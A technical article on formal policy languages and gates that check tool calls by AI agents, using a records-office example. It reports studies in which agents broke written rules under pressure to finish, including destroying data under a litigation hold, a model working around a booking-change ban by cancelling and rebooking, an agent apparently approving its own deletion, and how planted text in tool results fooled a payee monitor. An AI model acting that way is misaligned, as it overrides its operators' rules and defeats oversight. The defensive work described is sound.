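# Formal specification of permissions and obligations for tool-using AI agents

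## What it means to specify what an agent may and must do

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model calls tools to act on other software, for example to read records, send mail, move money or delete files. Organisations that run such agents usually keep their rules about these actions in documents meant for human readers. A formal specification restates the rules in a language with exact definitions, so that the rules and the facts of a case together determine what the agent must, must not and may do. Deontic logic studies how statements about obligation and permission follow from one another. Philosophers have worked on it since the 1950s and computer scientists since the 1980s.

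### How a tool-using agent works

A language model produces text and runs nothing itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the loop in which an application acts on that text. The developer first gives the model a list of tools and the shape of each tool's arguments. The model responds to a user's request either in words or with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as delete_record(17). The application runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and either makes another call or gives an answer without one, which ends the loop. The recorded sequence of calls, results and user messages is the agent's trace.

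A call runs only if the application executes it, so the application can block any call. A gate is a program outside the model that checks each proposed call against the rules and allows or blocks it.

The gate often needs more information than the call itself to decide whether to allow it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a set of events (messages, tool calls, tool results) and an ordering that records which events came before which others and may have influenced them. The paper treats the model as a black box and makes no assumption about why it proposes a call. In the leading example, an agent reads a vendor's document containing a planted instruction, reads a confidential file, and then tries to email an outside address. The same email call would be harmless if its body drew only on a public document. Rules for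 agents therefore have to refer to traces and to facts about the world, and a list of allowed and forbidden tools will rarely be enough.

### A running example

Consider an agent in a records office. It has six tools: read_record, export_file, encrypt_file, send_mail, delete_record and notify_officer. The office has given it these rules:

1. The agent may read any record in a case that the requesting clerk handles.
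2. The agent must not export a file that contains personal data, unless the records officer has approved the export.
3. If a record is a medical record, the agent must encrypt its file. If a record is a court record, the agent must encrypt its file.
4. The agent must delete a record once its retention period has ended. The agent must not delete a record under a litigation hold (an order to preserve evidence for a lawsuit).
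5. When a person asks for a copy of their own record, the agent may mail the copy or export it.
6. If the agent exports a file in breach of rule 2, it must notify the records officer within one hour.

A new clerk could work with this page for months before finding a problem, but it leaves many questions unresolved. Rule 5 seems to allow an export of personal data that rule 2 forbids. Both halves of rule 4 apply to an old record in an active lawsuit. And if an agent knows that a file is either medical or from a court, but not which, it has no single sentence in rule 3 to apply.

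### Why a policy in the prompt is not a specification

Developers usually give an agent such rules by pasting them into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation, and relying on the model to follow them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how well this works on τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. In the airline part of the test, one mid-sized open model made 353 calls that changed data, and 234 of them (66.3%) violated policy clauses that the researchers had encoded for checking.

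*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organisations where an agent could not both achieve the user's goal and follow a written rule. In some tasks, the agent could finish only by destroying mailboxes under a litigation hold. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the surrounding software pressed them to continue until the task was done. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the figures were 4.7% and 8.5%. Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this, since under pressure to finish, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the agent had been shown the rule's text. Violation rates also varied enormously between models, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. A better model may therefore prevent most violations, but it remains true that the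 same text in the same place goes with very different behaviour depending on which model reads it and under what pressure.

A perfectly obedient model would still have to work out what the text requires. The 66.3% figure in the airline test depends on a strict reading of the clause about customer confirmation. Under a more permissive reading, which Yu and colleagues call the batch reading, the figure for the same calls is 36.8%.

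Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a related problem. The airline policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. When customers were in distress, the model cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification", or it upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flight. These actions were graded as failures, but the policy's wording did not settle whether it forbade one operation or every route to a changed flight. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic's testers added a sentence stating the broader intent. People who write such tests can also lose track of their own rules. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for an earlier version of the airline test keeps only 26 of its 50 tasks, partly because some official answers contradicted the policy.

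*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as a function that takes the current state and a proposed tool call and returns "permit" or "deny". The written policy defines one such function, and the organisation's real requirements define another. A policy gap is the set of state–call pairs on which the two differ. In one of the paper's cases, a shop's written policy let customers exchange an item only for a different option of the same product. The shop wanted to replace a broken chair with an identical one but had not written down that exception, so an agent that followed the text perfectly would wrongly refuse the exchange.

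Sometimes a rule is well written but the agent lacks the facts it needs to apply it. In one test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026), a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The personnel department has left a planning document with pay guidance among the folder's three files, and only that department and management may see it. Nothing in the tool results reveals the restriction. Across 60 cases of this type, five recent models each carried out the forbidden action in 54 to 59. Missing facts of this kind seem to be normal for written rules. *ActPlane* (2026) studied the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. It found that 64% of the statements in them were policies, and that 74% depended on context that nobody could fix in advance.

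What, then, does a specification have that a policy text lacks? *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) names two conditions for any guarantee of enforcement: a formal language with precise semantics, and typically a well-defined vocabulary of actions. A rule that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for their email example meets both:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

The line is written in Datalog, a simple logic language from database research. It means that the gate denies an action a if a sends something outside, untrusted input has influenced a, and a carries sensitive data. Further rules define "influenced" and "carries" in terms of the order of events. Given any finite list of facts, the rules return exactly one verdict, so engineers who disagree about a case can compute the answer.

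The answer may still be wrong if the office forgot an exception, and the formal rule will then repeat the mistake every time it is applied. Palumbo and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy they receive reflects what its owner wants. No one can prove that a formula matches an English sentence that has several readings. Formalising has the more modest benefit of forcing the author to choose one reading and making that choice visible, along with the facts on which each rule depends.

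### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A function that returns "permit" or "deny" for each call cannot express all six of the office's rules. Suppose the agent exports a file in breach of rule 2 and then does nothing for a day. It has now broken rule 6 as well, but the gate had no further call to deny. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of policy languages now common in industry, such as Cedar and Rego, which determine whether an action may go ahead but have no built-in way to state what must follow it. In the paper's examples, anyone who reads a regulated dataset must log the access within 60 seconds, and anyone who installs software on a production machine must tell the security chief.

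Deontic logic starts from the duty. Write O(x) for "the rules require x", where x is a statement such as "the agent encrypts file 17". A prohibition of x is an obligation that x not happen, O(¬x), with ¬ for "not". The standard definition of permission is then

P(x) = ¬O(¬x),

or in words, the rules permit x when they do not require its absence. On this definition silence is enough to permit an action, which is a weaker notion than an explicit grant such as rule 1. An office that wants its gate to block everything without a grant will need the stronger notion as well.

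### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system built on these definitions is standard deontic logic, or SDL. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains it using possible worlds, which for an agent can be thought of as the different ways a run could go. Relative to any given world, the acceptable worlds are those in which everything obligatory happens. O(x) is true if x holds in all acceptable worlds, and P(x) is true if x holds in at least one. The only condition is that there is always at least one acceptable world.

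Record 17 is a medical record with personal data, and the officer has not approved any export of it. If we consider only whether the agent encrypts, exports and mails the file, there are eight possible runs. Rule 3 excludes the four without encryption, and rule 2 excludes every run with an export. This leaves two acceptable runs. In both, the agent encrypts the file and does not export it, but it mails the file in only one. So O(encrypt) and O(¬export) are true, as are P(mail) and P(¬mail).

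SDL contains ordinary propositional logic, including modus ponens (from x and x → y, infer y), and adds two axioms and a rule:

- **K:** O(x → y) → (O(x) → O(y)). If the rules require that x brings y with it, and they require x, then they require y.
- **D:** O(x) → ¬O(¬x), which by the definition of permission is the same as O(x) → P(x). Whatever the rules require, they also permit.
- **Necessitation:** if x is a theorem of the logic, so is O(x).

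Each of them follows from the picture of acceptable worlds. If x → y and x both hold in every acceptable world, so does y, which is K. D holds because there is at least one acceptable world, and no world can contain both x and its negation. A theorem is true in every world, including the acceptable ones, which gives necessitation. In the logic of necessity, what is necessary is true, but the corresponding principle for obligation, O(x) → x, is deliberately left out because it would mean that nobody ever breaks a rule.

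Two consequences of these axioms are important for policies. The first, which can be proved in four lines, is inheritance: if x entails y, then O(x) implies O(y).

1. x → y is a theorem, by assumption.
2. O(x → y), by necessitation.
3. O(x → y) → (O(x) → O(y)), by K.
4. O(x) → O(y), from 2 and 3 by modus ponens.

If an agent must notify the officer within one hour, it must notify the officer. The same principle, that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory, takes us from "the agent must encrypt the file" to "the agent must encrypt the file or delete it", because any statement entails its disjunction with any other. The second statement is true in the acceptable worlds, but as an instruction it appears to offer a choice that rule 3 does not give.

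The other consequence is aggregation: O(x) and O(y) together give O(x ∧ y), where ∧ means "and".

1. x → (y → (x ∧ y)) is a tautology.
2. O(x) → O(y → (x ∧ y)), by inheritance.
3. O(y → (x ∧ y)) → (O(y) → O(x ∧ y)), by K.
4. O(x) → (O(y) → O(x ∧ y)), from 2 and 3; in other words, (O(x) ∧ O(y)) → O(x ∧ y).

For record 17, aggregation combines two rules into a single duty to encrypt the record and not export it, and the agent has to find a course of action that meets both parts.

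Not everyone accepts the system. Necessitation makes every tautology obligatory, so the agent "must" either delete record 17 or not delete it. McNamara and Prakken note in *Introduction*, a survey of the field, that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright left the rule out of his original system for this reason. The rule is harmless for an agent, since no trace can violate such a duty. Axiom D causes a more serious problem because it rules out conflicting obligations, while rule 4 yields both O(delete) and O(¬delete) for an expired record under a litigation hold. Under axiom D these two obligations contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer because specialists no longer treat the system as the standard.

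It remains the common point of departure, and people still apply it. *PolicyKG* (2026), a system that uses language models to translate the policies of institutions into formal rules, adopts its axioms and renders "Students must register before classes begin" as

∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes))),

where ∀x means "for every x". The first sentence of rule 3 has the same form: ∀r (Medical(r) → O(Encrypt(r))).

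### When a new fact removes a duty

Rule 2 causes a different problem. Suppose the office writes its main clause as Personal(r) → O(¬Export(r)), and the agent learns that record 17 contains personal data. The agent derives O(¬Export(17)) by modus ponens. The officer then approves the export. The prohibition should lapse, but it cannot, because SDL, like classical logic, is monotonic. A proof remains valid when premises are added, so new facts can add conclusions but never remove them. If the office adds Approved(r) → P(Export(r)), the agent can derive both the prohibition and its negation.

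The obvious repair is to write the exception into the condition:

Personal(r) ∧ ¬Approved(r) → O(¬Export(r)).

This is correct, and manageable for one exception. But the office will think of others, such as a court order or a medical emergency, and each will require changing a rule that worked. A worse problem is that the agent must now establish that the officer has not approved the export before it can derive the prohibition. If the approval database is down, the agent cannot establish this, so it cannot derive the ban on exporting personal data when the office would most want it to hold.

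People instead assume that the ban applies until they learn of an approval. McNamara and Prakken illustrate this with a salt shaker. If you ask for mine, I should let you use it, but it doesn't follow that I should if I also know it contains poison.

Working systems for agents already depart from monotonic logic. One of Palumbo and colleagues' Datalog rules denies a protected call if there is "not HasApproval", and Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false. The denial therefore holds until an approval is recorded. Joshi and colleagues get a similar effect by ranking rules. In their example, an organisation bans the export of regulated datasets, a second rule permits it for agents with a credential from the compliance authority, and an explicit priority puts the permission above the ban.

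Default logic is a general theory of such rules. Its basic unit is the default rule, "if B, then D, unless something known rules D out", and further information can force us to withdraw D. The office originally phrased the export ban in almost this form.

### From von Wright to language-model agents

Ernst Mally published a system of deontic logic in 1926, but a technical flaw made whatever ought to be the case equivalent to whatever is the case. The field began with von Wright's 1951 paper, which observed that obligation and permission are related much as necessity and possibility are. The possible-worlds interpretation followed around 1960. In the 1980s, computer scientists recognized that computer systems can also depart from what they ought to do. Khosla and Maibaum used deontic logic to specify such systems in 1987, and Meyer rebuilt it on a logic of program actions in 1988. Others later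 applied it to database rules that users can break, such as the rule that a borrower ought to return a library book within three weeks. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (2003), by Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, covered six executable agent languages, including IMPACT, which has built-in deontic operators. Agents of that period ran on rules written by hand. A language model's next action can't be determined by reading its code, and older deontic languages are now being used to gate its tool calls. For example, the AgenticRei system of Joshi and colleagues builds on Rei, a deontic policy language that predates the current generation of agents.

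### The steps of the task

Specifying an agent's rules starts with choosing a language and deciding whether the rules refer to tool calls or to their outcomes. The airline had trouble with cancelled and rebooked flights because it left this undecided. The next step is to write the permissions and obligations, with their exceptions, and then to decide which rule prevails when two conflict, as the two halves of rule 4 do.

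Someone has to check the rules before they go into use, and part of this work can be automated. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model drafts the rules and a deterministic program looks for syntax errors, mismatches with the tools' actual arguments, contradictions, and rules that can never have any effect. Such checks catch real mistakes. In one draft that Yu and colleagues examined, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" had become a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication.

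Testing comes last and finds errors that inspection misses. Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over recorded traces of an agent running without a gate. One rule for a tool had passed all the structural checks but would have blocked 95.9% of the calls to that tool in runs where the agent had done its job correctly.

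## Choosing what the rules refer to and the language they are written in

Rule 4 of the records office requires the agent to delete a record once its retention period has ended. Suppose a clerk deleted record 17 by hand this morning and its period ended at noon. If the rule requires an action, the agent must still call delete_record(17), which will fail. If it requires an outcome, the agent has no obligation left because the record is already gone. The rule's wording fits both readings, so its author has to choose one before writing a formula. The author must also decide whether the rule applies to a single call or to the whole trace, and which sources the gate trusts for the facts. These decisions largely determine which language is suitable.

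### Actions or outcomes

Duties are usually safer to state as outcomes. A check of the database at the end of the day will show whether an expired record still exists, whoever was supposed to delete it. Prohibitions are harder to write. Rule 2 covers only exporting, so an agent that pastes a medical history into an email and calls send_mail breaks no rule. The outcome the office wants to prevent is personal data leaving without approval, which at least two of its six tools can cause.

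But a gate checks a call before it runs, so there is no outcome to inspect yet. To enforce a rule about outcomes, it needs a description of what each call does. Sometimes a list is enough. For example, the Datalog rule quoted earlier denies any "external send", and a separate definition can list the tools that count as one. An action language allows a fuller description, with a notation for specifying when each action is possible and what it changes, directly and indirectly.

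Either approach depends on narrow tools. In their paper on *Sapien*, a policy engine built at Google, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast `send_money(recipient, amount)`, whose arguments show its effect, with `run_python(source)`, where the gate would have to analyse an arbitrary program. They disabled a tool like `run_python` in one of their benchmarks for every agent they tested.

### One call or the whole trace

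Rule 1 depends only on the pending call and a few facts about the clerk and the case. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules action-local. It calls a rule relational if it depends on data from earlier in the trace, and metric if it also depends on how long ago something happened. Rule 6 is metric because it has a one-hour limit. The paper puts judgements about the meaning of free text in a separate class, because they cannot be made by checking the structure of a trace.

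Their banking example is relational, like the earlier email that carried a confidential file. In each of two runs, an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run it pays a supplier whose account number the lookup returned, and in the other it pays an account that appears only in a planted email.

The researchers first flagged every transfer without an earlier approval, then only transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The harmless sample is small, but across 700 harmless runs pooled from many models, the second rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

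An office can also move the history out of the rule by recording the officer's approval in a database field. Rule 2 then refers only to one call and the field's current value. This is the easiest arrangement where such a database already exists, but ordinary program code, outside the rules, then determines when an approval begins and expires.

### Whose word counts as a fact

A rule about approved exports is only as reliable as the record of approvals. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets a strict standard for the gate. Its design must not rely on any assumption about the model's behaviour, it should generally treat tools and their outputs as untrusted too, and outside content must never widen the agent's permissions. If the model calls `export_file` with `approved=true`, the gate should therefore ignore that argument.

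But many of the facts that rules depend on come from tool results. Kekatos and colleagues tested a payee rule against an attacker who can write into those results. The rule treated an account as known if its number had appeared in a field labelled as a sender or recipient. They added one line in that format, naming the attacker's account, to the 403 attacked banking runs that the rule had flagged. The rule then cleared 94% of them. They changed the definition so that an account counts as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself issued. With this change, the rule cleared none of the runs containing the added line, and its results on the original runs stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool would still get past the rule.

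Approvals are harder because the agent's own actions are easily mistaken for them. In the same study, any earlier tool call counted as an approval if its name contained a word such as "confirm", "approve" or "verify". In one recorded run, the agent called confirm_for_deletion and then delete, and the monitor raised no alarm. That is the right result if confirm_for_deletion asks a person to confirm, but if the agent can complete that call alone, it has approved the deletion itself.

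A user's statement can establish only some facts. A customer can confirm a booking, but a clerk cannot approve an export, because rule 2 gives that power to the records officer. Users also need a chance to give their approval. AgentDojo, a widely used collection of planted-instruction attacks, allows only one user message per run, so an agent cannot propose an action and wait for an answer. Kekatos and colleagues found no approvals in its 6,899 recorded runs with GPT-4o. In 1,039 of 1,980 runs of τ-bench, a customer-service test whose policy requires confirmation, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed any data.

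For rule 2, the gate should itself look up whether a file contains personal data, and should read approvals from a register that only the officer can write to.

### Cedar, Rego and XACML

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what. A request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, such as the time of day. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies it to agents, with conditions that read a tool call's parameters from the context. Rule 2 might look like this, with a general grant of exports followed by the ban:

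```
permit (principal, action == Action::"export_file", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"export_file", resource)
when   { resource.personal }
unless { resource.exportApproved };
```

According to Cedar's documentation, the engine denies a request if any forbid rule matches. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and denies it if none does. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.

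The version above can fail when a field is missing. If evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar skips that rule, so that one faulty rule cannot block every request in a running system. Suppose file 17 has no exportApproved field because the officer has never looked at it. Reading a missing field is an error, so Cedar skips the ban, and the general grant lets the personal data out. The author should test for the field first by writing "resource has exportApproved && resource.exportApproved". *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a validator that catches this mistake in advance, provided the office has declared the field optional.

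Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, and has its roots in Datalog. The same rule reads:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "export_file"
    not banned
}

banned if {
    data.files[input.file].personal
    not data.approved[input.file]
}
```

A rule applies only when every line in its body holds, and two rules with the same name are alternatives. A missing approval now has the right effect because, as in Datalog, the "not" succeeds and the ban applies. But a file that nobody has classified has no "personal" flag, so it wrongly escapes the ban. The Cedar rule has the same problem. An author can fix it in either language by permitting exports only for files that are approved or marked as free of personal data.

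XACML is an older standard, written in XML. In XACML, Rule 2 would have the effect "Deny" and a condition on the same two facts. The policy containing it would name a combining algorithm, such as "deny overrides", to combine the results of several rules into one. According to Joshi and colleagues, XACML can also attach "obligations" to a decision, which are instructions to the enforcing program. XACML has no way to track what happens to those instructions.

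### AOPL

Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo published the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, AOPL, in 2008. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, set out its syntax. A policy contains statements about permitted(e), where e is an elementary action, and obl(h), where h is an action or the negation of one. Either can appear with ¬ in front. A strict statement has the form "obl(h) if condition". A defeasible one, which allows exceptions, has a label and the word "normally". Rule 2 needs two defeasible statements and a preference:

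```
d1(F): normally obl(¬export(F))  if personal(F)
d2(F): normally ¬obl(¬export(F)) if personal(F), approved(F)
prefer(d2(F), d1(F))
```

The first line prohibits the agent from exporting a file with personal data, and the second lifts that prohibition when there is an approval. The preference makes d1 inapplicable whenever d2's condition holds. A strict statement always takes precedence over a defeasible one, so no preference is needed between them.

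After the officer's approval, this policy no longer obliges the agent to refrain from exporting, but it does not permit the export either. Standard deontic logic would derive the permission by definition. AOPL leaves the two notions separate, and an author who wants "not permitted" to coincide with "obliged not to" must add two rules:

```
¬permitted(e) if obl(¬e)
obl(¬e)       if ¬permitted(e)
```

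Tummala and Inclezan suggest that Gelfond and Lobo left the link out to allow different interpretations. Without it, an office can distinguish an action that nobody has authorised from one that somebody has forbidden. But a policy can also imply both obl(delete(17)) and ¬permitted(delete(17)) and still count as consistent, so someone has to search for such pairs.

AOPL is defined exactly by translation into answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a program can have several stable sets of conclusions, called answer sets. For a given policy and state of the world, an action e is strongly compliant if permitted(e) is in every answer set, and non-compliant if ¬permitted(e) is in every answer set. If neither is in any answer set, the action is underspecified. If two "normally" statements conflict over e and the policy gives no preference between them, there are two answer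 sets, one with permitted(e) and one with ¬permitted(e), and e fits none of these categories. Tummala and Inclezan regard this as a flaw in the policy.

An AOPL policy sits on top of an action language, which describes how actions change the state. The officer's approval is an action that makes approved(F) true, and approved(F) stays true until another action changes it. A policy can therefore depend on past events if the state records them. A strict rule has no exceptions, but an agent can still break it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) presents a nurse-scheduling program, built on an extension of AOPL, in which the planner can break a strict rule and incur a penalty.

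### Rules over the history of events

Temporal logic refers to the trace directly. Kekatos and colleagues use metric first-order temporal logic, in which □ means "at every moment" and ◆ means "now or at some earlier moment". Their general pattern is that every destructive call needs an earlier approval:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

Rule 2 has the same form: □ ∀f (export(f) ∧ personal(f) → ◆ approved(f)). The quantifier ∀f ensures that the approval is for the same file as the export, which a simple flag for "an approval has occurred" would not guarantee. A monitoring program such as MonPoly reads the events one by one and reports a violation for each f where export(f) ∧ personal(f) ∧ ¬◆approved(f) holds.

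Limits on time go into the operator. If approvals lapse after 24 hours, the violation becomes

```
export(f) AND personal(f) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] approved(f))
```

Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule of this type on a short log they had written for the purpose. After consent at hour 0, an export at hour 12 passed, but one at hour 48 violated the rule. After new consent at hour 50, an export at hour 60 passed.

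Without a time limit, a ◆ formula stays true once it becomes true. After the officer approves file 17, every later export of it satisfies the rule, even if she has since revoked her approval. The operator SINCE solves this problem. The formula "(NOT revoked(f)) SINCE approved(f)" holds if there has been an approval with no revocation after it.

A temporal formula can only check events that the trace records. The researchers checked recorded runs against five general rules that each require an earlier approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Because the recordings contain no approvals, the ◆ part of each rule, which looks for an earlier approval, was always false. Each rule therefore amounted to a list of risky tools and gave the same verdicts a keyword filter would have given.

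### Sapien's regular expressions

Sapien describes the sequences of calls that an agent may make in one task. Its notation extends regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, so that they match tool calls instead of characters. For the task "export record 17", a policy that respects rule 2 might be:

```
read_record(id=17)@r . export_file(id=PREDICATE(cleared))

def cleared(id):
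    return id == 17 and (not r.result.personal
                         or r.result.approved)
```

The dot means "and then". The marker @r stores the call and its result, and the Python function cleared checks the proposed argument against them. Other operators allow a choice (+), repetition (*) and two subtasks whose steps may interleave (||). The operator "defer" leaves a gap for work that nobody can foresee, such as the items on a to-do list. A language model fills the gap after the agent has fetched the list. A predicate can also use a language model's answer to a narrow yes/no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The other conditions still apply, so fooling the model cannot make the policy allow anything they forbid.

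To enforce the expression, the engine compiles it into an automaton, a network of states connected by the allowed calls. It then tracks every state the trace so far could have reached, together with the stored values. Suppose both halves of a task begin with an email search. After the first search, the agent could have started either half, so the engine keeps both possibilities until a later call rules one out. It blocks any call that no remaining possibility allows.

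In Sapien, a language model writes a new policy for each task using only the user's request and the tool documentation, which keeps planted text from influencing the model. Sapien is a poor fit for standing rules because the model is not given the office's six rules, and an expression written for one task cannot prohibit an action in all tasks. An office could put its rules into the tool documentation or enforce them with a second gate.

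The gain is large for rules specific to a task. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether the policy still allowed any route to the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for a plain list of allowed tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, Sapien's policies ruled out 64.6% of attacks with one of the models, compared with 32.4% for the list. Sapien can only block calls, so it cannot enforce a duty such as rule 4. An agent that gives up halfway through its work still complies with every Sapien policy.

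### AgenticRei

In June 2026 Joshi and colleagues presented AgenticRei, a gate with built-in terms for duties, waivers and priorities. An extractor intercepts each tool call or message to another agent after the agent framework has checked its format. It reduces the call or message to a subject, an action and a resource, such as (records agent, export, file 17), and discards any accompanying credentials from issuers that are not trusted under the policy.

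The policy engine then looks for rules that match the triple and returns PERMIT, PROHIBIT or DEFAULT-DENY. It returns DEFAULT-DENY if no rule covers the action or if a timeout or internal error occurs. Finally, software around the agent either runs the call or replies with a description of the violation. When a permission carries a duty, this software adds the text of the duty to the tool result for the model to read. A separate obligation manager records the duty's deadline and raises an alarm if the deadline passes. Each decision is logged with the matching rule and a fingerprint of the rule base, so an auditor can tell which version was in force.

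Rules are objects in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard notation for classes and their relations. There are permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, and a dispensation releases the agent from an obligation. A further statement can rank one rule above another. Rule 2 takes this form, leaving out the definitions of the actor, the action and the constraints:

```
office:Ban a deontic:Prohibition ;
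    deontic:actor office:AnyAgent ;
    deontic:action office:Export ;
    deontic:constraint office:IsPersonal .

office:Grant a deontic:Permission ;
    deontic:actor office:AnyAgent ;
    deontic:action office:Export ;
    deontic:constraint office:IsPersonal, office:HasOfficerApproval .

office:GrantWins a metapolicy:RulePriority ;
    metapolicy:greaterPriority office:Grant ;
    metapolicy:lesserPriority office:Ban .
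```

A constraint can name a class, and the rule then covers every subclass. In one published example, a ban on reading protected health information also applies to treatment plans and genetic test results, because the accompanying ontology classifies them as protected health information. The engine works out these memberships when it loads the rules, so each later decision needs only a simple lookup of them. In preliminary measurements on one machine, the lookup took less than 1 ms and the whole decision less than 10 ms, most of it for HTTP traffic between the components.

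The longest example concerns an agent that makes payments. A prohibition stops it from making high-value payments on its own. A permission allows them if the agent presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy, and a priority places this permission above the prohibition. The permission carries an obligation to file a currency transaction report with FinCEN, the US agency that collects such reports. A dispensation waives this obligation if the other party is legally exempt, and a second priority places the dispensation above it.

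The policy as printed does some things that were probably not intended, though they don't count against the language. It contains no permission for ordinary small payments, so default-deny would block them all unless another policy allowed them. The permission for approved payments sets no minimum, so a small payment with treasury approval would also require a report, although the surrounding text requires reports only for payments above the legal threshold. No amount appears in the rules, because the extractor labels a payment as high-value before the engine evaluates it. The 15-day limit for the report is in a comment field, which has no logical effect.

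AgenticRei is a prototype that implements all four kinds of rule, the priorities and the reasoning about subclasses. It only simulates credential checks, comparing the issuer's name without verifying a signature. Work continues on connecting it to production agent frameworks and on deciding what should count as evidence that an agent has met an obligation. The evidence presented for the system consists of worked examples and the timings above.

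### Whether Cedar and Rego can express the same rules

Joshi and colleagues argue that current production engines, including Cedar and Rego, mostly cannot express these constraints. This could mean that a language lacks a built-in construct, so policy writers have to build it themselves, or that the language cannot produce the right verdicts at all. The documentation for Cedar and Rego mostly supports the first, weaker criticism, and on one point it supports neither.

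Cedar and Rego can both handle class hierarchies, although Joshi and colleagues say that a policy author using either language must write a condition for every type of resource or maintain a separate list. Cedar's `in` operator follows a hierarchy of entities through any number of levels. If a policy author makes "medical file" a child of "personal data", the condition `resource in Category::"PersonalData"` covers medical files, and a new kind of file needs one new entry in the data and no new rule. Rego has no such operator, but Cutler and colleagues got the same effect with its library function `graph.reachable`. OWL can go further, for instance by inferring an item's class from its properties.

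Duties are different, since neither language has a construct for them. Still, Open Policy Agent's documentation says that a Rego policy can return any structured data. The office could consult the engine after each completed call as well as before it, and write rule 6 as follows, reusing "banned" from above:

```
duties contains "notify the officer within one hour" if {
    input.event == "exported"
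    banned
}
```

An extra condition in the body would serve as a dispensation. Cedar always returns "allow" or "deny", along with the rules that determined the decision. According to Cedar's guide to writing policies, a rule can carry annotations that the engine ignores but other programs can read. An application could look up the deciding rule and find an annotation such as @duty("tell the security chief"). In both cases, other software must track the duty and its deadline, as AgenticRei's obligation manager does outside the logic engine.

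Priorities between named rules are also missing from both languages. In Cedar a ban always beats a grant, so the author has to write each exception into the ban with "unless". That can reproduce the verdicts of any fixed set of priorities, but every new exception means editing an old rule. In Rego an author can keep the priorities in a table. If "matching" is the set of rules whose conditions hold, this rule finds the ones that lose:

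```
defeated contains r if {
    some r in matching
    some s in matching
    [s, r] in data.priorities
}
```

A Cedar or Rego condition can specify which authority's credentials count by comparing the credential's issuer with a fixed value written in the policy.

So most of AgenticRei's constructs have workarounds in Cedar, but the workarounds have drawbacks. Cedar's analysis tool can prove that two sets of rules allow exactly the same requests, but it would report such rules as equivalent even if their annotations imposed completely different duties. An auditor who wants to know why a permission prevailed will also find it easier to read a named priority than to reconstruct one from conditions.

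Speed is unlikely to decide the choice of language. In a test by Cedar's own developers on a document-sharing policy, Cedar's median decision time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds as the data grew tenfold, and Rego's rose from 76 to 676 microseconds. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* describes a restricted part of Rego that runs in nearly constant time as rules accumulate, and warns that other policies can take longer. Even the slowest of these times is tiny compared with the delay a refusal causes. In the Sapien tests, each blocked call added 4 to 11 seconds on average, because the model had to propose another action.

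| Language | What a rule can refer to | Duties to act | Exceptions and priorities | Cost of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The request, attributes of entities, nested groups | No construct; annotations that other programs can read | "unless"; a ban always beats a grant | 4–11 microseconds (median, developers' tests) |
| Rego | Any structured data supplied to the engine | No construct; a policy can return a list of duties | Written by the author as conditions or data | 76–676 microseconds (median, document-sharing test); more for complex rules |
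| XACML | Attributes of the request | Instructions to the enforcing program, without tracking | Combining algorithms | Depends on the implementation |
| AOPL | The current state and the effects of actions | obl(h), separate from permission | "normally", prefer; strict beats defeasible | One run of an answer-set solver; exponential in the worst case |
| Metric first-order temporal logic | Past events, their data and their times | Expressible; a breach shows only after the deadline | Written into the formula | One update per event; memory grows with the history a rule needs |
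| Sapien | Calls, arguments and results within one task | None | Written into the expression | Under 1 ms without an AI judge, after 43–148 seconds to write each task's policy |
| Rei, in AgenticRei | Subject, action, resource, classes, credential issuers | Obligations and dispensations | Named priorities between rules | Under 10 ms (preliminary) |

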